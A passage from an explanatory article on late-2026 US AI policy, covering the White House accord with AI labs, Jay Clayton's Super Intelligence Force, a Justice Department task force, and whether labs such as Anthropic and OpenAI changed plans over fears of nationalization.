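The White House took a much lighter approach to the industry as a whole. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because it doesn't change the reward for finishing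 first.

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as AFP reported. He had already rejected a pause and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

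The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about the middle of February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of the risks, planned a system for labs to report incidents, and warned them that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force didn't discuss new laws or rules. Its charter calls for responses under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* (2026). Those authorities include the Defense Production Act, so the responses need not be modest.

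In November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the new task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, which is closer to guarding the labs than taking them over. By early December, Axios still found no new laws and no real enforcement.

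Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true, since an intelligence chief now coordinates American AI policy. But the labs haven't merged, and the government is asking for speed without taking over anything.

### Has any company changed its plans?

Lab leaders have talked about nationalization, but none is known to have changed plans because of it. In March 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. OpenAI continued to raise private money and buy computing power.

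Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it both took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military. Musk called this a "good point". Karp advised cooperating with the Pentagon, but his advice had no bearing on whether labs should build AGI more slowly.

Axios reported that Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had slowed down in the autumn, pushing back its release schedule and delaying the start of training its next model by six weeks. He presented this as part of his case for pacing, at a time when some of the company's staff thought its best models were too dangerous to release. The report does not link the delay to fear of a government takeover.

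Better evidence would be an internal memo showing that a lab moved a launch date because it expected a government takeover, or a lab that sped up just after a credible threat while its rivals didn't. The February ultimatum could have provided the second kind of evidence, but Anthropic and its rivals were already moving fast.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that it expects to stay in business. Its commitments to Amazon run until April 2036, at least eight years after Aschenbrenner's date for the Project. Either its leaders think a takeover is unlikely, or they assume that whoever runs the company after one will keep paying Amazon.
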